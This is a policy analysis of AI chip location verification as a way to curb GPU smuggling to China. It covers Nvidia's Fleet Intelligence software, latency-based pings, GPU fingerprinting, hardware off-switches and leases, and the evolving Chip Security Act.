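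Nvidia offered the feature as part of optional software for managing large numbers of GPUs. This free software, now called Fleet Intelligence, shows operators where their GPUs are, monitors their condition and uses cryptography to check that nobody has tampered with them. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* says the software uses the delays and telemetry, the routine data that servers send about their operation, to assess whether chips are at authorised sites.

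An optional tool does little to stop smuggling, because smugglers will not install it. Nvidia has begun to make its own tool compulsory for some customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported on 6 November 2026 that computing providers in Southeast Asia had to join Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia cloud partners. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require all "neoclouds" (mostly young companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software.

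Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). That is about half of one per cent of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips. The new requirement should raise the number considerably. It covers mid-sized cloud companies, which a smuggler might pose as, but it would not cover a buyer that claimed to be another kind of business, such as the supposed property business in the Florida case. Nvidia also plans to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

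Honest companies may have good reason to accept monitoring. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company that also sells in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the software if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. If the tool were free and helped with approval, a company that refused it would draw attention to itself.

Nvidia earns money from the customers it would be monitoring, and it could lose a buyer each time it finds a diversion. After the Megaspeed scandal, it may still want to find them. Even so, regulators would have to trust Nvidia to run the landmark servers properly and report bad results promptly.

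### CSET's assessment

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes a more independent system its main recommendation. CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen judged each way of locating chips by four criteria, which roughly require that officials can confirm the result (verifiability), that it places the chip precisely enough (accuracy), that cheating is hard (security) and that officials can run the check repeatedly (repeatability).

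They reviewed physical, mail and video inspections, inventory software, and several kinds of geolocation, including GPS. Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

Avellar and Grunewald, by contrast, rated inspections by mail as highly effective. CSET's view seems safer, because an owner could quickly fly a chip back from China.

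CSET compared the two remaining methods, inspections and pings, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would detect. In the simulations, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. CSET calls the cost of a ping system "feasible but non-trivial", which is more cautious than IAPS's figure of less than $1 million.

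The advantage of pings is plausible. At about $2,200 in staff time per visit, $12.5 million would pay for some 5,700 inspections, about three times as many as BIS carried out for all goods in fiscal 2025. The same money could run landmarks that check every connected chip every day. Random inspections can reveal a large diversion but would identify few of the missing chips. CSET compared the methods by how many diverted chips each would detect, which favours checking every chip. That measure is sensible for enforcement because investigators need to know whose chips are missing.

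The agreement among the 10 million scenarios is limited evidence because they are all variations on one model. Nobody has yet run such a system against smugglers on a large scale, and Feldgoise himself said that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling the added costs would deter.

CSET recommends a central system, in which a single body knows where each chip should be and is responsible for reporting when it is somewhere else. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. It would keep this responsibility even when a chip changed hands several times. If each owner had to report on its own chips, a company that diverted chips would be responsible for reporting the diversion.

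Under CSET's plan, BIS would certify a third party to run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results. This would avoid conflicts of interest, and BIS would not have to rely on the seller's word. Avellar and Grunewald would instead give the landmarks to manufacturers, who could probably build them sooner. Nvidia, for example, already has some.

At first, companies could use any method that met the four criteria, not just pings, while the industry developed and tested its options. BIS could later require the best method or continue to let companies choose. CSET would also keep a small number of physical inspections, mainly to follow up on suspicious results.

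The researchers expect pings to give BIS leads by flagging chips outside their intended locations, and to force smugglers to spend money on evasion. But CSET also warns that the system has "significant shortcomings" that limit its net value and have received too little attention.

### Where the method falls short

The most obvious gap is the time before installation, when a chip is in a box without power or a network connection and so cannot reply. Smugglers usually divert chips during this period, as Company-1 allegedly did. Pings could not have revealed that diversion as it happened, and could only have shown afterwards that the chips had never come online.

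Chips that are switched off have the same problem, as do chips in data centres that the owner keeps off the public internet for security. Some of those owners will be banks, hospitals or governments with legitimate reasons. Their chips could perhaps connect through a channel that carries only the signed numbers, but the owners would have to agree to it, and each extra machine on the way would add delay.

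Congestion, indirect routes and firewalls can slow the reply from a chip outside China so much that the delay no longer rules out China. These problems can only add time, so a landmark server can send repeated requests and use the fastest reply. Repetition helps with brief congestion, but if the route always takes a detour, the operator has to put a landmark closer to the chip.

A smuggler could put a computer near the landmark to answer for the chip. The computer cannot sign without the chip's key, so it would have to forward the landmark's number to China and wait for the signature, and the delay would reveal the distance. The trick works only if the smuggler has the key. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to the chip might be able to extract it.

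Someone who controls a landmark can report a false reply time, as Avellar and Grunewald point out. Honest landmarks might not expose the lie. Suppose a corrupt landmark in Singapore reports a reply in one millisecond from a chip that is really in Shenzhen. An honest landmark near the corrupt one would get a reply in 30 milliseconds, which is consistent with a chip in either city. A careful operator would therefore require fast replies from at least two landmarks in the same area, run by different companies.

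A speaker quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that regularly confirm that their neighbours are still present. This would reveal the removal of a server from a data centre, even without any landmark. But because it shows only that the machines are together, it would miss the removal of a whole data centre, which is roughly what The Information's sources said had happened with the Blackwell chips allegedly sent to DeepSeek.

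The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for a bill to require location checks, concedes that a software system is easier to deceive than protections designed into the hardware. It argues that pings would deter large projects most, because a smuggler would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips at once. That is probably right for faked locations, since the deception can fail on any one chip. But leaving thousands of chips disconnected is no harder than leaving one, so the deterrent works only if failing to reply has consequences.

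A ping can show that a chip has not physically gone to China. As Tech Policy Press objects, though, even a correct location does not show who is using the chip, because people can use it remotely.

### What a silent chip should trigger

IAPS treats a chip as suspicious if it has never reported its location or has stopped reporting it. It also suggests looking for sudden changes in the delay of a chip's replies. If a chip has replied to a landmark in 3 milliseconds for months and then starts taking 35, somebody may have moved it, although the data centre may only have changed its internet provider.

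Most chips that stop replying will have innocent explanations. Avellar and Grunewald cite a replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, about 16,000 of the 3.6 million chips outside the United States and China would stop replying each year through failure alone. That is almost nine times the number of end-use checks BIS completed in fiscal 2025, so BIS could not send an officer to look for each one.

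Patterns across many chips are more informative. A company with 10,000 chips would expect about 45 failures a year at that rate. If 500 of them stopped responding in the same week while the rest kept working, hardware failure would be an unlikely cause. A power cut or network fault would probably affect a whole section of the building, and the chips would later respond again. BIS or its contractor could first repeat the ping, then ask the owner for an explanation, and then request a video check or visit the site if the answer was unconvincing. Avellar and Grunewald recommend this kind of sequence, with pings as the first check.

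Chips that never come online deserve the most attention, because smugglers tend to divert chips before anyone installs them. The seller could set a deadline, perhaps 90 days after delivery, by which each chip had to answer a landmark near its declared address. Company-1 would have had trouble meeting this deadline, because its real servers could not have answered from Southeast Asia if they were already in China.

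Company-1 could have claimed that its data centre was behind schedule. Such delays are common, and it would be unfair to treat every delayed buyer as a smuggler. But an inspector could then pick a few servers at random, have the staff connect them in the warehouse, and wait for signed replies. If the owner refused or the servers did not reply, the manufacturer could stop further deliveries while BIS investigated.

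## Hardware that ties a chip to its identity and place

A timed reply is good evidence of a chip's location only if that chip sent it and honest replies all take nearly the same time. Otherwise a smuggler can have another machine answer, or hide the delay from the extra distance within the normal variation in reply times. Researchers have proposed a remedy for each problem. Some have also proposed chips that stop working unless they have recently passed a check, so a chip that never answers would be useless to its owner.

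### How a copied key defeats the check

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that an owner who could read a chip's secret key could load it onto another device, which would then respond in the chip's place. According to Tee and Happel, Nvidia's Confidential Computing, the security system that holds these keys, is not meant to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, which a smuggler has. It is unclear whether extracting a key would take expensive laboratory equipment. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes physical attacks on Intel processors that cost less than $1,000, and reports that recent attacks of this sort have extracted the keys Intel's chips use for attestation. Nvidia's GPUs may be harder to attack, and a smuggler would have to extract a separate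 key from each one, but a single cheap computer could then probably respond for thousands of chips.

Rezabek and colleagues propose adding a second proof of identity, from a security module that the data centre's operator has certified. This ties a machine to a known company's building. They have tested the method on Google's cloud. It would not help much against a company like Company-1, because that company would be certifying its own machines.

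### Fingerprints instead of keys

Tee and Happel would replace the key with a measurement of the chip itself. Manufacturing leaves tiny physical differences between any two GPUs. Their software makes the GPU's processing units race to read and increase a shared counter, over many rounds. The order in which the units reach the counter varies between GPUs, and the record of that order is the chip's fingerprint.

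A smuggler could record a single fingerprint and replay it, so the server also sends a random number, called a seed. The seed changes which parts of the chip take part in the race and how long they wait, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. Before selling the chip, the manufacturer would run the software with many seeds and record the fingerprints. A server would later send the chip one of those seeds and compare the resulting fingerprint with the recorded one.

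In May 2026 Tee and Happel published a test in which they ran the software on 24 rented H200s, ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds. They treated eight of the ten runs as the manufacturer's record and the other two as later checks. A single check matched the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time. Using the better match from two checks raised this to 100 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100.

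That is a good result for 24 chips, but avoiding errors across a large fleet would be much harder. The interval allows an error rate of 1.5 per cent, which would mean 54,000 errors each time a server checked the roughly 3.6 million AI chips outside the United States and China. Tee and Happel also do not yet know whether a fingerprint survives shipping, temperature changes and years of use.

The manufacturer would also need almost 12 hours to register each chip for five years of daily checks. The server can safely use each seed only once, so each chip would need about 1,800 seeds, with eight runs per seed at 2.9 seconds per run. Weekly checks would cut registration to under two hours. The manufacturer would then have to guard the records, because anyone who stole them could answer the server's checks in place of any chip.

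The fingerprinting software's 2.9-second running time is a bigger problem for location checks. A smuggler who made the software run 1 per cent faster, perhaps by overclocking the GPU, would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide the 26-millisecond round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen. Running the fingerprint separately from the ping would not solve this, since a smuggler with a copied key could answer the pings in Singapore and forward the fingerprint requests to China. Until the software is much faster or its running time is very predictable, fingerprinting can help identify a chip but cannot replace the key in a distance check.

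### Why honest delays give a smuggler room

Even with a secure key, the person running the check has to decide how slow a reply to accept. If honest replies vary a lot, a strict limit rejects honest chips, while a loose one leaves time for a signal to travel to another country and back. Rajaraman and colleagues express this room as a distance:

hidden distance = fibre speed × (acceptance threshold − fastest honest reply) ÷ 2

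The threshold was set to accept 99.9 per cent of honest replies. In simulations of 5G CATS, it was 2.60 milliseconds above the fastest honest reply. A signal travelling at 200 km per millisecond can cover 260 km and return in that time, so a smuggler could hide about 260 km of extra distance.

5G CATS achieves this narrow gap by putting a 5G radio and security circuits in the same package as the GPU. The reply then bypasses the server's operating system and network card, which add delay and which the owner controls. A licensed carrier would run a private 5G cell at each approved site, using a type of 5G service meant for time-critical work such as remote surgery.

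Rajaraman and colleagues compared this with ordinary 5G and with PowerCATS, an earlier design that two of them had helped develop. PowerCATS sends its messages over power lines, where electrical noise makes precise timing difficult.

| | Ordinary 5G | 5G CATS | PowerCATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median round trip | 40.25 ms | 3.92 ms | – |
| Acceptance threshold | 56.40 ms | 5.72 ms | 10.6–14.2 ms |
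| Estimated hidden distance | 3,928 km | 260 km | – |
| Relay length at which the check rejects every reply | 2,000 km | 300 km | – |
| Farthest the checking server can be from the chip and still expose an attacker 3,000 km away | Fails at any distance | 1,410 km | 291–619 km |

Ordinary 5G does badly because the chip has to wait for a turn to transmit, which came only every 10 milliseconds in the simulated network. A reply that arrives late from a distant chip is often sent in the same turn as a prompt one. A 750 km relay should add 7.5 milliseconds to the round trip, but it added less than 1 millisecond to the median. The comparison with PowerCATS is less reliable because the PowerCATS figures come from a formula that assumes messages never queue, while the 5G figures come from simulated traffic.

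If a relay can hide up to 260 km of distance, a check can show that a chip supposedly in Bangkok isn't in China, but it can't do the same for Hanoi, which is only 140 km from China. Repeated checks would help in Hanoi, because the 260 km figure assumes that every relayed reply is as fast as the fastest honest one, which can't go on for long. When Rajaraman and colleagues counted failures over many checks, they caught all 20 simulated chips that were relaying over 100 km, typically after 374 checks.

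These results all come from a simulation with one chip per cell, 300 metres from the base station in clear view, and no other traffic. A real data centre could have thousands of chips sharing a cell. Rajaraman and colleagues also specified several parts that they did not simulate:

- A check of the chip's reported cell against the carrier's own records, to expose a fake base station.
- Two 5G features that would let the chip reply without first asking for a turn and use shorter time slots. These might make real replies faster than the simulated ones.
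- The digital signatures that protect the first exchange of keys.

The hidden distance also depends heavily on the carrier's settings, rising to 973 km when time slots last one millisecond instead of a quarter of a millisecond. It is unclear how to set the threshold without the owner interfering. An owner who slowed the chip's replies during calibration would get a looser threshold and more room to cheat.

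### Designs that act on a failed check

A ping system only reports a failed check, and officials or the seller decide what to do. PowerCATS instead responds to a failure by erasing a key that the chip needs to start up, which disables the chip permanently. 5G CATS gives the chip a short-lived "execution lease" each time it passes a check. If the lease runs out, the chip stops computing until it passes again.

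The two designs affect honest owners very differently. If a threshold wrongly rejects one honest reply in a thousand, an honest chip has about a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 1,000 checks. With one check a day on 3.6 million honest chips, the permanent rule, which is triggered by a single failure, would destroy about 3,600 on the first day, worth $90 million at $25,000 each. When Rajaraman and colleagues applied this rule to their simulated 5G CATS replies, it locked 11 of 20 honest chips.

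Rajaraman and colleagues tested the leases only by applying the rules to recorded reply times. Under the lease rule, none of the 20 chips would have stopped for more than one round. The system flags a chip as suspicious only after nine failures in its last 1,000 checks, which should happen to an honest chip about once in a million such periods. That estimate assumes that failures are independent, but a network fault could make every chip in a building fail together.

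Very short leases could still be disruptive, because chips training one model work in step and a single halted chip can delay the rest. If each of 10,000 chips needed a new lease after every check, about ten would fail and stop each round. A lease that covered three checks would avoid nearly all of these interruptions, since a chip would have to fail three times in a row before it stopped.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a chip with thousands of small circuits that perform essential tasks, such as directing data, only while they have permission. Even 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. The paper suggests permissions that last for days, to give owners time to repair a broken connection. The circuits would lose their permission whenever the chip lost power, so a chip that smugglers unplugged and shipped to China would arrive with no permission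 left.

The circuits check permissions with a public key, so the chip contains no secret for a smuggler to steal. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the circuits are still vulnerable because they are physically exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. Petrie's design relies on having many circuits for protection, since an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip.

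Petrie's design leaves open who should receive permission. A front company in Malaysia could request permission for chips that were actually in China and forward the codes. The off-switch would therefore still need a reliable location check, although the smuggler would bear the burden of passing it.

O'Gara and colleagues describe milder licences that let a chip do a set amount of work and then slow it down instead of stopping it. They cite a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock functions already in their chips. At the other extreme, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes an enclosure that permanently disables the chip if it detects tampering. They say this is needed only when the hardware must guarantee how someone will use a chip in future, and that an enclosure that shows signs of tampering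 is enough to confirm past behaviour.

| Response to a failed check | Cost to an honest owner if the failure is a mistake | Effect on a smuggler |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the seller or BIS | An inquiry, perhaps an inspection | May lose future supplies but keeps the chip running |
| Slower operation | Delayed work until the next licence | A less useful chip |
| Suspended lease | Interrupted work until the chip passes again | No use of the chip until it passes a check |
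| Permanent disabling | A replacement chip | Permanent loss of the chip |

Suspending a chip seems clearly better for export enforcement than permanently disabling it. Suspension deprives a smuggler of the chip's computing power for as long as the checks fail, and it lets an honest owner recover from a mistake.

### The argument over "kill switches"

Nvidia opposes any mechanism for disabling its chips remotely. Its August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that such a control would be a "single point of failure" that hackers or hostile governments could exploit. Its GPUs also run medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems, where a wrongful shutdown could be dangerous. Nvidia accepts phone features such as remote wiping because they are optional and the user controls them, but it calls a hardwired switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control".

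The statement's main example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Nvidia says the access itself made users trust it less.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to take this position, since Chinese regulators had summoned it over alleged backdoors only days before, but the danger is real. Petrie acknowledges that destroying every copy of the authorising keys could permanently disable all the chips that depend on them, and that a thief could use stolen keys to issue unlimited permissions. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places, requiring several parties to approve each use and giving different batches of chips different keys. These measures reduce the risk, but Nvidia could reasonably answer that a chip without an off-switch doesn't have it at all.

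Nvidia's case against location reporting is much weaker. A chip only has to sign a number to answer a ping, which gives nobody the power to stop the chip or read its data. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports mandatory location checks, says this is fundamentally different from the Clipper Chip, which let the authorities read encrypted messages. In the same week as Nvidia's statement, the Taipei Times (2025) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had confirmed discussions about changing chips or their software for better location tracking, not remote disabling.

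The threat Nvidia described had a basis in lawmakers' proposals, though. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who has designed chips, had planned a bill that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes early versions of the legislation that told officials to study slowing chips down or adding a kill switch. It also warns that the required security mechanisms could create vulnerabilities. Even simple location software could contain a flaw that hackers exploit.

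Later drafts have moved towards reporting only. A proposal from June 2026, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or physical changes for location checks, though this wording does not forbid a kill switch. The amendment also excludes chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres, which addresses much of Nvidia's concern about medical scanners.

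Foster said in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could implement the location measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Location reporting avoids the dangers of an off-switch, but only a chip that needs regular permission to run would stop working by itself. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that their checks can detect violations but not enforce the rules on their own.

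### The wait for new chips

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip designers would need one to four years to add new security hardware to all the leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If work started now, they would stop being useful for this between 2030 and 2034. Ansari cites a similar estimate for hardware that measures a chip's computing, with 18 months to four years for development and then four more years for the chips to spread widely.

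None of this hardware can be built into existing chips, including the hundreds of thousands that smugglers have probably taken to China. Petrie and Aarne say a firmware update might add permission checks to some existing chips sooner. But those checks would be easier to defeat than dedicated circuits, and a smuggler with a working chip has no reason to install the update. Chips without the new hardware would also become more attractive to smugglers, who could keep buying them second-hand for years.

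## The Chip Security Act and the dispute over mandatory tracking

New security hardware is years away, but Congress is close to requiring checks on the AI chips that companies already export. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a reliable way to tell whether an exported chip has gone to China or another barred destination. Lawmakers included the Act in the annual defence bill, but neither chamber had voted on the bill's text when it was released on 8 December 2026.

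### From a separate bill to the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the US Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. A week later, four Republicans and four Democrats, led by Bill Huizenga of Michigan, introduced the House version, the *Chip Security Act* (2025).

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the government to explore using "new and existing location verification features on advanced AI compute", as quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. This recommendation commits the administration to exploring the technology but not to requiring its use.

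In August 2025 Huizenga drafted an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) in the US House of Representatives that would have added the Act to that year's defence bill. The draft still contained drafting queries, including "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" The Act did not pass that year. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia, with White House backing, led a successful campaign to remove another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the same defence package.

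Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) said the Supermicro indictment of March 2026 gave the effort new urgency. A week after the indictment, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill. Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote, but the official record, as copied by the bill tracker wtfvote.us in *Chip Security Act*, shows a vote of 42 to 0. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said the United States needed confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

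Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle to including the Chip Security Act in the defence bill. He first signalled support for the Act and two other export-control bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). This was just before he led the hearing at which Jensen Huang admitted that smuggling was happening. The Business Times credits lawmakers' anger at Huang with pushing the package forward.

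Five days later Mike Rogers, an Alabama Republican, put forward the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The House could vote on the bill that same week, and the Senate would then have to pass it and the president sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act is now far more likely to become law than it was as a separate bill.

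### What companies would have to do

The amendment Huizenga offered to the defence bill in June 2026 sets out the requirements in detail. Negotiators may have changed some of them by December. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators had softened another of the three bills, the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment.

The June amendment would apply the rules to AI chips and servers that the manufacturer designed or marketed for data centres. It would exempt gaming GPUs, ordinary central processors and network switches, as well as factories such as TSMC's that make chips to another company's design.

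The duty would arise when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A server already in Malaysia when the rule takes effect would therefore not be covered until its owner sold it or sent it to another country. The amendment also does not direct Commerce to apply the rule to chips inside the United States. That leaves a large gap, because someone who hides an export will not first equip the chips for tracking. Hsu's company in Houston shipped chips to China from American warehouses, and the Florida defendants allegedly bought theirs in Alabama. Nvidia could close much of this gap by putting the same software on every data-centre chip it sells, but the amendment would not require this.

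The amendment defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly. Any of these would count:

- Periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site.
- Periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for. These are a company's assurances, not the cryptographic proofs that chips produce. They have to come from an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable, and Commerce must be satisfied that the American company keeps secure, continuous control of the chips.
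- Timed signals between the chip and a trusted landmark server.
- Any other method, or combination of methods, that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

These are alternatives, so a law often described as a tracking mandate could leave many chips without any tracking technology. Commerce would choose among them and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept Microsoft's assurance about its own data centre in Singapore but demand timed signals from a new cloud company in Kuala Lumpur. That would be sensible, since Microsoft is far less likely to divert its chips.

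Commerce would have 210 days from enactment to report its recommended mechanisms to Congress, 270 days to propose a rule and a year to issue the final one. If the president signed the bill in late December 2026, the final rule would be due in late December 2027. Unless Commerce proposed the rule before its deadline, it would have only 95 days to collect comments and revise the proposal.

The amendment leaves open who would be responsible for each chip, which matters because a server may change hands several times before anyone uses it. When proposing its rule, Commerce would have to ask the public which kinds of companies the requirement should cover. Once Commerce decided, a violation would count as a breach of the Export Control Reform Act.

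Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export-control powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

### Who would hold the location data

The CAIS Action Fund says that companies, not the government, would hold the location data and would notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It stresses that agencies would not get a live feed of chip locations.

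That accurately describes what the bill would require, but the bill would also allow Commerce to do more. Under both the Senate bill and the June amendment, Commerce could verify where an exported chip is and who owns it, and keep a record of every such chip's location and current user. The June amendment would also let it demand the necessary information from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution or physical security. Commerce could use these powers to build a chip registry, though it would not have to.

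Some countries restrict the transfer of certain data across their borders, so Commerce would also have to explain how companies there could comply with mandatory tracking.

### How the bill changed

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House committee passed in March 2026 and compares its deadlines with the original ones. The June amendment made further changes.

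| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House committee text, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement due | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What it must achieve | Location verification | Reliable verification of whether a chip has gone to a barred destination, as far as practicable | The same, as far as Commerce's own recommendations allow |
| Audits and company assurances | Not listed as options | Accepted | Accepted |
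| Reports to BIS | Required if a licence holder gets credible information of diversion or tampering | Required if a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted | Commerce may require them, for the same reason as in March |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Use of stronger mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |
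| Record of every chip | Optional | Optional | Optional |

Some of the loosening was already in early drafts. A US House draft from July 2025 listed audits and company certifications as acceptable, and Huizenga's August 2025 draft had the one-year deadline. Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. The timing is consistent with this, since trade groups complained to the committee in July 2025, but it doesn't prove it.

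The change in what companies must report to BIS is probably more important than the change in deadlines. Under the Senate bill, a seller that learned nothing about its chips had nothing to report. Under the March text, companies would have to report any chip that never responded to a location check, once its owner had had a reasonable time to repair the fault. This was an improvement, because chips that never come online are the ones smugglers are most likely to have diverted. The June amendment keeps the wording but lets Commerce leave the reporting duty out of its rule. If Commerce did so and also accepted annual audits, the law might add little to the end-use checks BIS already does.

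### Disputes about fact

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, has led the opposition to mandatory tracking on the grounds that it may not be technically feasible. In July 2025, the SIA and other trade groups asked the House committee for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any legislation, Transformer reports. In March 2026, the SIA called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

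Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's original sponsors, gave a very different account in November. According to Newsroom America, he said that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, they replied, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster wants the bill to pass, but the CAIS Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as saying that location-verification software is "technically feasible to develop".

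Nvidia's actions since then are better evidence than either statement. The company is making its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for many cloud providers, so it is hard to argue that a chip cannot report its rough location. The SIA is right that such a system is untested against determined smugglers, which is an objection to relying on it but does not show that companies cannot build it.

The trade groups also want proof that the technology works "at a global deployment scale" before Congress requires it. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because companies that oppose deployment can then cite the lack of deployment as a reason for delay. Nvidia could now supply some of the evidence from its own programme by publishing how often the software reports the wrong location for a chip or loses contact with it.

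CSIS points out that a missing signal often has an innocent cause. Large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, and many data centres sit behind firewalls or are "air-gapped", meaning that they have no connection to outside networks. Supporters reply that such sites could use audits or company assurances instead. That would make compliance possible, but it would also give smugglers a reason to claim that their data centres are air-gapped, so Commerce would need to decide which buyers can use that option.

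CSIS also says that VPNs, proxies and artificial delays could deceive location checks. That claim overstates the weakness of timed signals, which are designed to resist all three.

Timed signals would cost little by the industry's standards. IAPS's yearly estimate for landmarks assumes 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each, according to Transformer. But the demonstration on H100s used Google's cloud servers, so a network might not need much new equipment.

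CSIS warns that designing a leading AI chip costs $500 million or more and that major design changes take two to three years. The June amendment does not require new hardware for location checks, so those figures do not apply to it. James Petrie, who designed the off-switch with thousands of small circuits, told Transformer that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary encryption key. IAPS estimates, according to Transformer, that implementation could take as little as six months, half the time the June amendment allows.

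CSIS expects exporters to face other costs too, including new compliance procedures, audits and plans for responding to alarms, which would involve legal, engineering and sales staff. Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist writing in Tech Policy Press, argues that honest companies would bear most of this burden while experienced smugglers carried on through shell companies. Honest companies would do most of the paperwork, as they do under nearly all export rules, but whether smugglers could carry on would depend on how strictly Commerce treated buyers whose chips never responded to location checks.

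Hoefer warns that hackers would target a tracking system, and that the system might reveal sensitive locations. CSIS similarly argues that any channel that lets chips "call home" gives attackers another way in.

The CAIS Action Fund replies that timed signals would locate a chip only to within about 50 miles (80 km). Operators already collect more revealing information, such as each chip's power use, which can suggest when a company is training a model. The 50-mile figure seems optimistic, since only the best of Alpay and Alpay's three tests matched it, but a less precise check would better protect privacy.

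A central record of every chip's location and user would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and the bill's supporters say much less about that risk. The drafts include some protection for the chips themselves. The August 2025 draft did not require mechanisms that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The June 2026 draft changed this to "meaningfully undermine", which seems to tolerate small risks.

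### Disputes about policy

Even if everyone agreed on how well tracking worked, they could still disagree about how much foreign business to risk for it, how strict to be, and whether the export controls are worth enforcing.

Nvidia's public objections have focused on hidden access and remote shutdown. Transformer describes the company's concern about tracking as part of the same problem, because overseas customers may not trust chips that the US government can monitor or control. CSIS shares this worry and thinks chipmakers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit by selling products with fewer political conditions.

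CSIS's main example is from July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20. The regulator cited claims from American experts that the chips could track users' locations or be disabled remotely.

This shows that Beijing can use even a proposed tracking law against Nvidia, since Congress had not yet passed one. But it is weak evidence of how other customers would behave. Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so it had its own reasons to discourage them from buying the H20. It also opposes the American controls, and when lawmakers moved in July 2026 to add the three bills to the defence bill, it denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

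CSIS also points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which cancelled or reconsidered purchases of the American F-35 fighter partly because of concerns about American control through its software. That comparison is more relevant because these countries are friendly to the United States, though rising costs also influenced them. A cloud company that wants the fastest AI chips has few alternatives to Nvidia, and according to Transformer, Huawei remained far behind in quality and scale in 2025. The risk of losing customers would grow as rival chips improved.

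The CAIS Action Fund argues that tracking could increase exports, because without tracking the United States has to choose between restricting whole regions and tolerating smuggling. The November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries supports the argument, since BIS chose it specifically because of diversion. An honest buyer in Malaysia might well prefer a location check to waiting about two months for a licence.

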